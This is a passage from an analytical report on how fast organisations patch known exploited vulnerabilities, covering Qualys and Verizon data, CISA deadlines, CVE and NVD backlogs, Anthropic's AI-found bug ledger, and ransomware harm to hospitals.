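
where *n* is the number of open machines with a record for that week and *d* is the number that staff patched during it.

Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners and supplied data to Verizon, has published a curve of this kind in *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. The paper draws on about a billion records from more than 10,000 organisations. Each record, or instance, is one KEV flaw on one machine. Day 0 is the day CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, and instances fixed earlier count as closed on day 0. Each year runs from November to October.

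| Share of instances still open | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| After 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| After 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| After 182 days | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| After 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Total instances | 68.7 million | 120.8 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

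Organisations improved on the day-28 measure for two years, then fell back to their 2022–23 level. The first year is a poor baseline because CISA had only just launched the catalogue.

The area under a survival curve is the average time an instance stays open. Joining Qualys's published points gives an average of roughly 67 days open in the first year after listing for 2024–25, up from about 49 the year before. Around three-quarters of those 67 days come after day 28, although organisations have closed nearly two-thirds of the instances by then. An organisation would therefore reduce its exposure more by dealing with its slowest machines than by patching the quick ones a few days sooner.

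Qualys makes a similar calculation for Follina, a 2022 flaw that let attackers run code through a doctored Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated about 33,000 machine-days of exposure. More than a third of that exposure came before disclosure, 19% came between disclosure and day 23, when the typical organisation had finished patching, and 44% came later.

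The curve is least reliable at its far end. Qualys describes 47 million instances as still unresolved after twelve months, but notes that CISA listed some flaws too late in the period for a full year of observation. Qualys thinks this makes the far end look slightly better than it is. It could also make it look worse, if the analysis counts instances as open on day 364 without having observed them for that long. The rise from 27% to 35% at day 28 is more reliable, since most flaws had at least four weeks of observation.

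### How 9 days and 43 days can both be right

In each of the last two years, Qualys found a median of 9 days between detecting an instance of a vulnerability and closing it. That median excludes instances that nobody closed. These made up 9% of the total in the latest year, and including them would raise the median only to about 11 days.

Most of the gap between 9 and 43 comes from different definitions of a repair. Qualys counts each machine separately. If Verizon's "fully" means on every affected machine, as the word suggests, then an organisation's repair time is that of its slowest machine.

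A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every machine has the same chance of getting the patch each day, whatever happens to the others, and half have it by day 9. The chance that all *n* machines have it by day *t* is then

(1 − 2<sup>−*t*/9</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Setting this to one half gives the median time for the whole organisation, which is 9 days with one machine, 27 with five, 44 with twenty and 65 with a hundred. Real organisations may finish sooner than in the model, because staff often update many machines together, or later, because some machines are far harder to patch than others. The model implies a mean of 13 days per machine, while the mean in Qualys's data was 23.6.

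The same effect explains how organisations could close 91% of instances but fully remediate only 26% of flaws. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of repair, a flaw on 14 machines would be fixed on all of them only 27% of the time.

The most useful measure of patching speed depends on the attack. For an intruder who needs only one way in, the time to full repair is a better guide than the 9-day median, because the last unpatched machine is enough. The median is also a poor guide to the damage from a worm that spreads from machine to machine, and the survival curve is better because the damage grows with the share of machines still unpatched.

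The curve can also be used to check the game by Landolt and colleagues, in which users install a patch at a steady pace and all have it after nine weeks. The organisations in Qualys's data start faster, closing 65% of instances in four weeks, compared with 44% in the game. But a fifth of their instances are still open after 13 weeks, whereas in the game none are. A defender-first window would therefore leave more people exposed for longer than the game implies.

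### Whether a heavier load caused the setback

Qualys thinks the year was bad because organisations had too much to do, even though they worked as fast as before. Instances grew 78% in a year and nearly eightfold over the four years. If Qualys is right, this is evidence of the overload that worries supporters of pacing, and it appeared before the most powerful flaw-finding models did.

Some of the evidence for this explanation is weak. Qualys points out that the average time to close an instance fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, and concludes that organisations got faster. But that average excludes instances that were still open, which made up about 9% of the total in the latest year and 4% the year before. If each of those eventually took 200 days to close, the average would have risen slightly, from about 38 days to 39.

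Qualys also measures patching time from when a scanner first detects the flaw on a machine. On that measure, the share of instances still open after a week rose by only 1.9 points in the latest year, from 58.3% to 60.2%. Measured from CISA's listing, it rose by 8.1 points. More than half of that rise came from organisations fixing a smaller share of instances before the listing (12.1%, down from 16.6%). Slower repair of flaws that organisations had already detected therefore explains little of the 8.1-point rise.

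The growth in instances is also an imperfect measure of the growth in work, because Qualys gains records when it signs up customers or when existing customers scan more machines. Qualys attributes the growth partly to wider coverage in its main text, but says in its appendix that the number of organisations grew only modestly. Verizon's count of separate flaws at the median organisation rose by 45% in a year, much less than Qualys's count of instances.

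One update can also fix many flaws. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) describes a Windows update that covers about 1,100 CVEs. A hospital would install it once on each machine, so its work need not grow in proportion to the number of flaws. The extra work falls mainly on Microsoft, whose engineers have to write and test the fixes.

Capacity has also grown. Organisations closed 285 million instances in 2023–24 and 480 million in 2024–25, an increase of 68%. The foreword to Qualys's report says that the volume of critical flaws "surged 6.5x", but this is based on the number of instances that organisations closed, which reflects how much defenders fixed at least as much as how many flaws they faced.

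### Whether repair has a "speed of light"

Verizon, as quoted by the security company runZero, suggests that these data might be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for remediation, a theoretical limit on how fast organisations can repair flaws. Its reason is that organisations "at their very best" fix 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. Zafran, another security company, quotes Verizon as finding that this rate "barely moved" through three years of new tools and official pressure. The yearly figures in Qualys's table are slightly higher than the quoted range, at about 37% to 42%.

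Organisations may be able to patch faster even though the average has stayed the same for four years, because that average combines very different machines. For flaws on laptops and other user devices, the median time to close is consistently under 14 days, even when a flaw affects millions of them. Firefox gets most of its users onto a new version within about a week. For servers and network equipment, the median is often months, and it was 232 days for one flaw in Cisco's network software. If the mix of machines changes little, the average will change little too, however fast the quickest organisations become.

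Most organisations also had little reason to finish in a week. Even US agencies, which had official deadlines for KEV flaws, usually got two or three weeks, according to runZero. Organisations did improve over a longer period, with the share of instances still open after 28 days falling from 45% in the first year to 27% in the third.

A developer releasing a model now should expect most instances of a newly listed flaw to still be unpatched a week later, but the data are not good evidence that this will be true in every future year.

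### Whose machines are in the data

Verizon's and Qualys's figures come largely from organisations that use a commercial scanner. Qualys's customers include a majority of the Fortune 100, while a county hospital without a scanner doesn't appear in its records. Such a hospital would probably patch more slowly than average, but large organisations aren't always fast. Poireault (2026), in *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*, reports a survey by the software security company Chainguard in which billion-dollar companies were twice as likely to leave critical flaws unpatched, partly because they feared disruption.

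Counting instances gives the most weight to flaws that are on the most machines. A company with one flaw on 100,000 laptops and another on 50 firewalls can close 99.95% of its instances by patching all the laptops and none of the firewalls. An attacker can still get in through any of the firewalls.

Weighting the data differently can give a much higher unpatched share. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) sorts KEV flaws by type of product and averages the share of machines that organisations had not fixed. The average was above 50% in nearly all categories and highest for development tools. Tenable and Qualys have different customers and may have measured at different times, so weighting is probably not the only reason for the gap from Qualys's 9%. But the 9% does not give the chance that a particular kind of system is still unpatched after a year.

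The companies that supply the data also sell remedies. Abbasi, who heads threat research at Qualys, argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap, and recommends an automated approach that Qualys sells. Tenable concludes that organisations need "exposure management", which it sells. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but it gives them a reason to put the most alarming ones first. Qualys's foreword, for instance, reports that organisations repaired 88% of 52 prominent flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them. Attackers had already exploited 29 of the 52 by the day of disclosure, so organisations could not have patched those in time, however fast they worked.

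### Measurements since mid-2026

Several newer reports came out between September and November 2026, but none repeats Verizon's or Qualys's measurement, so it is hard to tell whether patching has slowed since Mythos Preview.

Moody's, the credit rating company, found a median of 87 days to patch a known exploited flaw, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. That is about twice Verizon's 43 days, but the two companies used different datasets, so the difference doesn't show that patching has slowed. The Moody's figures were published in October, but they may not cover the summer. Verizon's report, for example, came out in May with data that ended the previous October.

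ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems (reported in Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). Delays this long will hold up the protection that supporters of early access expect such providers to pass on to small customers, whichever model the providers have.

Fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release, according to a Microsoft figure reported by Windows Forum. Qualys's curve for 2024–25 implies that organisations had fixed around 45% of instances of a vulnerability two weeks after CISA listed it. The two figures count from different starting points, but they show no sign of a sharp change for better or worse. Either way, two weeks is a long time to leave a vulnerability unpatched, since the security company Rapid7 found that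 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 companies. Between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were at least 90 days old. These figures cover only flaws that remain open, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical repair takes. A company that finds 100 flaws a month, fixes 95 of them almost at once and never fixes the other five would have 120 open flaws after two years, and 105 of them (88%) would be more than three months old. Detectify's figures are good evidence that companies neglect some flaws, but they would also fit a company that repairs nearly everything within days.

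### Deadlines for US agencies

Under the deadlines CISA set in 2021, agencies had to report their progress on KEV flaws but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA revised the deadlines in June 2026, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Its officials cited Verizon's figures of 26% and 43 days as evidence that defenders were already struggling.

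The deadline now depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers can automate the whole exploit, and whether it would give them control of the system. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. runZero describes 14 days as a fairly normal outer limit for less urgent KEV flaws.

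The curve, on which 60% of instances are still open a week after detection, is a poor guide to whether agencies can meet the three-day deadline. It covers every KEV instance, while the deadline applies to few of an agency's flaws. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day rule and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. An agency can therefore speed up its urgent repairs by postponing others, without increasing its total capacity. Atkinson reports a similar finding from FIRST, an association of incident response teams. Only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were in the KEV catalogue or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%, and the number that needed action had stayed nearly flat.

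Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section and now works at runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA had set three-day deadlines for 31 KEV flaws before it issued the directive.

Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP applies matching rules to cloud providers from the same date, about six months earlier than it had planned. Providers that need longer can work under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, and lose their certification if they still don't comply by then.

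These deadlines will be a better test of the "speed of light" idea than four years of averages, because agencies now have a reason to finish within days. Results for cloud providers will be harder to interpret, because FedRAMP doesn't require a provider to fully repair a flaw once it has shielded it so that attackers can no longer reach it from the internet or automate the attack.

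## Backlogs of reported flaws at maintainers and vulnerability databases

Data on patching speed leave out the earlier work by maintainers and by the databases that publish records of flaws. Work piled up at both in 2026, though some widely quoted figures exaggerate how much was waiting for maintainers.

### Published flaws more than doubled

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025.

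The yearly totals understate how fast the number was growing by then. CVE.ICU's count for 25 October was 86,430, according to Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026). The count therefore rose by about 560 a day over the next three weeks, more than four times the 2025 average of 132. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, didn't expect this. In February it predicted about 60,000 for the year, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, Computer Weekly reported. By June its forecast was still only 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

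The later of the two November counts is lower by about 2,600. Trackers may draw on different databases, update at different times, and disagree on whether to count withdrawn records. Even one company's figures can be hard to reconcile. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave the year's total as 93,450 on 9 November, which would mean nearly 6,800 new records in the next four days. VulnCheck may have taken the first figure some days before publishing it. The 3% gap between the two counts doesn't affect the claim that the total doubled, but a gap that size could easily obscure a change from one week to the next.

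CVE counts are harder to compare over time because more organisations can now issue the identifiers. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws and attacks, published records grew partly for this reason, but its data can't separate this effect from that of closer examination of software. The effect can be large for a single issuer. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, published three CVEs in all of 2025 and 146 between January and late October 2026. Some of those 146 flaws might previously have received an identifier from another body or none at all, so the 49-fold increase doesn't measure growth in the number of flaws in its projects or in the number people found.

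CVE counts also depend on issuers' practices. The Linux kernel team was the third-largest publisher of CVEs in 2025, but Jericho's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) notes that the team knowingly gives identifiers to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the grounds that "any bug could be a security bug". APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some issuers were clearing old backlogs and that more projects were publishing advisories through the code-hosting site GitHub.

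Josh Bressers of VulnCheck nevertheless thinks that AI-assisted searching accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". That is plausible, since the right to issue identifiers has spread over several years and would not easily explain a doubling in one. But Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) found that the share of flaws rated critical roughly halved as the total rose, so the number of critical flaws has grown far less than the total, if at all.

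CVE counts are also limited by the number of people available to write the records, so a low count can mean that a backlog is growing. FIRST warned that a dip often means people were ill or on holiday. The OpenJS Foundation published no CVEs during a three-week break in the autumn, although reports arrived at only slightly below the usual rate.

A high count of reported flaws can add more work for some teams than for others. FIRST told teams that maintain code to expect roughly double the work, but told teams that patch live systems to expect a steady load through the end of 2026. It thinks the patching teams' workload depends more on how many different products have flaws than on the number of flaws.

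### The National Vulnerability Database narrows its job

NIST's analysts added severity scores and product details to about 42,000 CVE records in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). That was some 6,000 fewer than were published. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that the backlog in NIST's vulnerability database kept increasing, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports. If the analysts had kept to their 2025 rate and still tried to cover every record, they would have fallen about 61,000 records further behind by mid-November.

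Since 15 April NIST has given priority to flaws that are in the KEV catalogue, affect US federal systems, or are in software that a presidential order classes as critical. It has also reduced its work in other ways, which The Hacker News (2026) lists. NIST no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the CVE's issuer has provided one. It reanalyses a changed record only if the change materially affects the information NIST added. It also moved unenriched records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", though users can email NIST to ask it to take a particular flaw out of that category.

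The last change reduced the official backlog without anyone working through it, so figures from before and after April are not comparable. A smaller backlog now would not be evidence that NIST had caught up.

Much of the work has moved to users. If the image library in the hospital's X-ray viewer falls outside the three groups, the record of a flaw in it may lack a list of affected products, unless the issuer wrote one. A scanner that depends on the database could then miss the library, and the hospital's staff would have to match the flaw to the viewer themselves or pay a company to do it. But vendors can fix flaws without enrichment. A browser that updates itself gets its patches whether or not NIST has scored the flaws, so the database's backlog reflects the capacity of one government team and is weak evidence of how fast vendors write fixes.

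With NIST doing less, more depends on the quality of the original CVE record. In September, CISA published a plan to improve that quality, *CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*. According to *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026), the plan defines four dimensions of quality and connects them to six lines of effort from an earlier strategy. When CISA announced that strategy, it promised more complete, accurate and timely records after what it called the programme's "Growth Era".

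Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that outside experts were sceptical of the plan. One complaint was that it didn't address software identifiers, the standard names that let a scanner match a record to a program on a particular machine. Another was that CISA hadn't released baseline measurements, without which nobody outside the agency will be able to tell whether the records improve.

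In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* describes one response, which calls for four structural changes to the whole CVE system.

### Anthropic's ledger, stage by stage

The most detailed public record of flaws waiting for repair comes from Anthropic's search of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with one entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

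These were the dashboard's totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

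Most of this queue is at Anthropic. Roughly 28,000 candidate flaws had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported to a maintainer. About 4,100 more had passed review but had not been reported through that process, although some are duplicates or bugs that maintainers would decline to fix. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it is holding back confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them.

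In VulnCheck's November post, the researcher Patrick Garrity called the results "a staggering failure". He counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. In *Glasswing*, a reply on the German technology site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) checked these numbers against Anthropic's dashboard. The numbers are correct, but Cornelißen argues that Garrity misread some of them.

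The first figure counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" from a model, before anyone has checked it. The second figure counts entries in the ledger, many of which show only a hash, or a hash with a status and a severity rating. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides the entries into 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

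The most important disagreement is over the number of fixes. The ledger lists 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard lists 629 as patched by maintainers. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, which may arise because the ledger withholds details until a flaw's disclosure period ends. VulnCheck has found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low, because software projects often publish a CVE when they release the fix.

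### How the fix rate depends on the denominator

Maintainers appear to have fixed almost nothing or a fair share, depending mainly on whether the count includes findings they couldn't yet have fixed. They can't patch a flaw that Anthropic hasn't reported, and they need time to patch one that it has. The oldest group of known size is the 1,596 findings that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. By November, maintainers had known about those for more than five months, well over the customary 90 days.

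| Findings counted | Share fixed, using the ledger's 217 | Share fixed, using the dashboard's 629 |
|---|---|---|
| All 37,966 candidates | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| The 5,087 reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| The 1,596 reported by 22 May | up to 13.6% | up to 39.4% |

The last row gives upper limits, because some of the patches must have been for flaws reported later. (The limits are approximate, since the May total may include duplicates that Anthropic has since removed.)

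*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 2,298 reported flaws in the ledger at the start of September, when the dashboard listed 421 as patched. By November, maintainers had known about those 2,298 flaws for roughly two months or more and had patched between 421 and 629 of them (18% to 27%).

That is far higher than the 0.6% implied by Garrity's headline figures, but still low. Cornelißen's organisation runs a small scanning service that has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen attributes this to careful checking before each report. Both services averaged about eight reports per project, so the volume per project doesn't explain the difference. But Cornelißen gives neither the age nor the severity of the 120 findings, and has an interest in promoting the scanning service. VulnCheck also has a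 commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells vulnerability data.

### What the critics get right

VulnCheck claims that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November while adding nearly 12,000 findings. This matches the ledger, but the dashboard shows 208 more patches over the same period.

Garrity also takes the jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as proof that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The September post describes 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for Garrity's worry.

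Anthropic admits, however, that it had already reported many of the duplicates, so some maintainers received the same bug more than once. It removed the duplicates from its totals in November.

Anthropic's accuracy figure is also easy to misread. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They also count a finding as valid if somebody had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, no attacker can normally reach the code. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a report describes a new flaw that needs repair, which is what maintainers need to know.

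On that measure, the results can be much worse. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public, VulnCheck says curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

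The curl project had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the reports it had decided on. This is consistent with the 94.2%, which covers only findings that the firms reviewed. Curl may also be a hard case, because people have already searched it thoroughly and fewer real flaws are left to find. Stenberg had a similar experience in May, when hours of checking five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings yielded one low-severity flaw.

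Claude's severity ratings also add work for maintainers. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every finding is marked urgent, the ratings don't help maintainers decide what to fix first.

### Fixes that nobody outside can count

The ledger covers only Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects. Cornelißen points out that it omits flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. VulnCheck's count of CVEs attributable to Anthropic would also miss many of these flaws, since a company need not credit an outside finder for a flaw its own staff found.

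The missing number could be large. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in its June update, 622 in July and 974 in September, according to a Register story quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). We don't know how many of these Microsoft found with Mythos Preview, so they can't be added to Glasswing's results. But they show that a rich vendor can raise its output of patches severalfold within months, as Mozilla also did. The ledger mostly covers projects with far fewer people, so it gives a pessimistic picture of Glasswing as a whole, but perhaps a fair one of volunteer maintainers.

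### Reading capacity from a backlog

By Anthropic's count, maintainers patched 324 findings between 22 May and the start of September and 208 in the next two months, or about 100 a month in both periods. Reports to them rose from roughly 200 a month in the first period to about 1,300 a month in the second.

These figures fit Faghani's model of the repair queue, in which output stops rising once arrivals exceed capacity. If the maintainers had had plenty of time to spare, six times as many reports should have produced more patches.

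There are other explanations, though. Over half of the reports had reached maintainers only since September, so many patches may still be in progress. Many of the newer reports had also skipped outside review, so a larger share may be false alarms that need no patch. The reports are spread over 680 projects, and maintainers with spare time on one project usually can't fix flaws in another. The average is seven or eight reports per project, but a few projects may be overwhelmed while the rest are coping.

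Maintainers also choose what to fix first. According to a news story reposted on longform.social, by May they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. The dashboard then showed 97 patches across all 1,596 reports. If Anthropic counted both figures in the same way, maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws and about 2% of the rest. A long queue of minor bugs is much less worrying than an equally long queue of serious ones, and may show that maintainers are setting sensible priorities.

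A fix rate also leaves out the time maintainers spend examining reports they reject. When curl's maintainers reject a report, it can never lead to a patch, but it still counts as reported and not fixed unless Anthropic withdraws the entry. A project could clear its entire queue promptly and still have a low fix rate if most of the reports were wrong.

A growing backlog shows that reports are arriving faster than people finish them, but not how many those people could finish at most. Measuring that would require monthly counts of patches and rejections from a team that always had work waiting. A short backlog doesn't prove that maintainers have spare capacity, because the people who find flaws can hold back reports. Anthropic, for example, paces its reports to suit maintainers, which keeps their queues shorter and makes its own longer.

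### Maintainers cut back

Some maintainers have responded by limiting the reports they accept. The curl project stopped handling security reports for a period in the summer, which Stenberg called a "Summer of Bliss". Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts on GitHub and kept its private channel for serious flaws. This should greatly shorten the private queue, because more than 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg hopes that making these reports public will lead more people to help assess and fix the bugs, but it also lets attackers see them before a patch exists.

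The OpenJS Foundation followed curl's example and stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October, except for watching for emergencies. None occurred. September was still the foundation's busiest month on record, with 34 CVEs, all published before the break began. Gascón, who took part, says that unpaid volunteers do most JavaScript security work and that the foundation wanted to tell them it is fine to take a break. The foundation will probably take another break around the end of the year.

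Maintainers also receive AI-generated patches, which someone has to review. Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on the Linux kernel at the chip designer Arm, announced in November that he would mostly stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. He said AI-generated work had gone from appearing once a week to "half of what I see in review". An AI model that writes a fix for every flaw it finds would save such reviewers little time unless they could trust the fixes.

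The most hopeful account came from Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees it. Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true", that most other areas probably hadn't reached that point, and that the tide "may" be starting to turn. The Register put it more strongly in its headline, writing that he saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

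If Starovoitov is right, the backlog in that one part of Linux is shrinking. The AI tools may be running out of old bugs to find, as Faghani's model predicts for a temporary shock, or the developers may have become faster at fixing them. If old bugs are running out, other projects can expect their backlogs to shrink as searchers work through their code, though a more capable AI model could set off another surge of reports. If the developers have become faster, projects with fewer people may not see the same improvement.

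## Hospitals, local governments and other understaffed defenders

Some defenders were short of people and money long before AI models began finding flaws in bulk, and an average over all defenders can hide this. Suppose one hospital needs to install 8 updates a month and has the staff for 12, while another needs to install 5 and has the staff for 2. The second hospital's backlog grows by 3 updates a month, because the first hospital's staff don't work there. An average would miss this, since together the hospitals need to install 13 updates a month and have the staff for 14.

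Averages can hide the effects of an attack in the same way. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) covers the week in 2017 when the WannaCry worm struck the UK's National Health Service. Total activity across all NHS hospital trusts did not differ significantly from normal, but at infected hospitals, daily admissions were about 6% lower and emergency admissions were 4% lower.

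### Why attackers left small targets alone

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone ask why so many badly protected organisations have escaped serious attack. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication. Since attackers had plenty of easy targets, Murphy and Stone conclude that the main limit on attacks was the number of skilled people willing to carry them out.

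A criminal who weighs costs will attack only if the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost of the attack. Suppose an attack takes $20,000 worth of skilled labour and succeeds one time in ten. It is then worth trying only on a victim who would pay more than $200,000. If AI does most of the work and the cost falls to $2,000, the minimum payoff falls to $20,000, which a small clinic might pay. (These numbers are invented.)

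AI can also help people with little training carry out attacks, and it may make arrests rarer. Investigators often identify attackers by the tools they reuse, the hours they work and how they name files, and an AI agent may leave none of these clues.

Older data support the claim that attackers used to pass over small targets. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) compared US hospitals hit by ransomware between 2016 and 2021 with those that were not. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays.

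| | Attacked | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hospitals | 163 | 4,368 |
| Average net operating revenue | $361 million | $222 million |
| Share making a profit | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| Share in rural areas | 26.4% | 48.9% |
| Share that are Critical Access Hospitals | 6.1% | 30.5% |

Critical Access Hospitals are small hospitals with few alternatives nearby. The table implies that attackers hit about 10 of roughly 1,340 such hospitals in six years, or 0.7%, compared with 4.8% of other hospitals. At the 4.8% rate, attackers would have hit about 64.

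The two groups had similarly advanced electronic record systems, so outdated records technology doesn't explain the difference. McGlave and colleagues suggest that criminals may have picked hospitals that could pay more. But large hospitals also have more employees to fool and more machines to break into, which could explain the difference instead. If so, cheaper attacks would raise the risk for everyone but wouldn't remove any special protection that small hospitals had.

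Criminals may also hold back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone doubt this restraint will last, because coordination is harder among many attackers and attackers can't predict how much damage they will do. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom.

AI also makes some defensive work easier, but organisations with older technology may benefit less. Every hospital's network is different, so someone who knows it has to do much of the work of fitting new tools around old ones.

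Many organisations increase security spending only after an attack. If attacks rise in many places at once, these organisations will all try to hire from the same small pool of specialists.

### What attacks do to patients

The best evidence of harm to patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which matches 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals with claims for patients in the traditional form of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay sets out the method in detail.

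A hospital under attack may send its sickest new patients elsewhere, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates. The researchers therefore looked at patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, and compared their death rate with that of patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. Patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have left, so the researchers then subtracted the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack.

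| Patients already in hospital | Extra in-hospital deaths per 1,000 patients | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks, compared with unattacked hospitals in the same state | 7.7 | 21% |
| All attacks, compared with hospitals that attackers hit later | 12 | 36% |
| Attacks that reportedly delayed care or diverted ambulances | 12.8 to 18.7 | 36% to 55% |
| Black patients, all attacks | 22.0 to 22.7 | 62% to 73% |

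The estimate of 7.7 is statistically weak on its own, because a result at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if attacks had no effect. The published study puts the relative increase at 34% to 38%. It also estimates that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*). That total leaves out nearly all younger patients.

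It is less clear how much life these patients lost. The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the extra deaths may have been among very ill patients who would otherwise have died soon after leaving hospital.

An attack on one hospital also affects others nearby, because patients and ambulances go there instead. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer, and more of them left without being seen.

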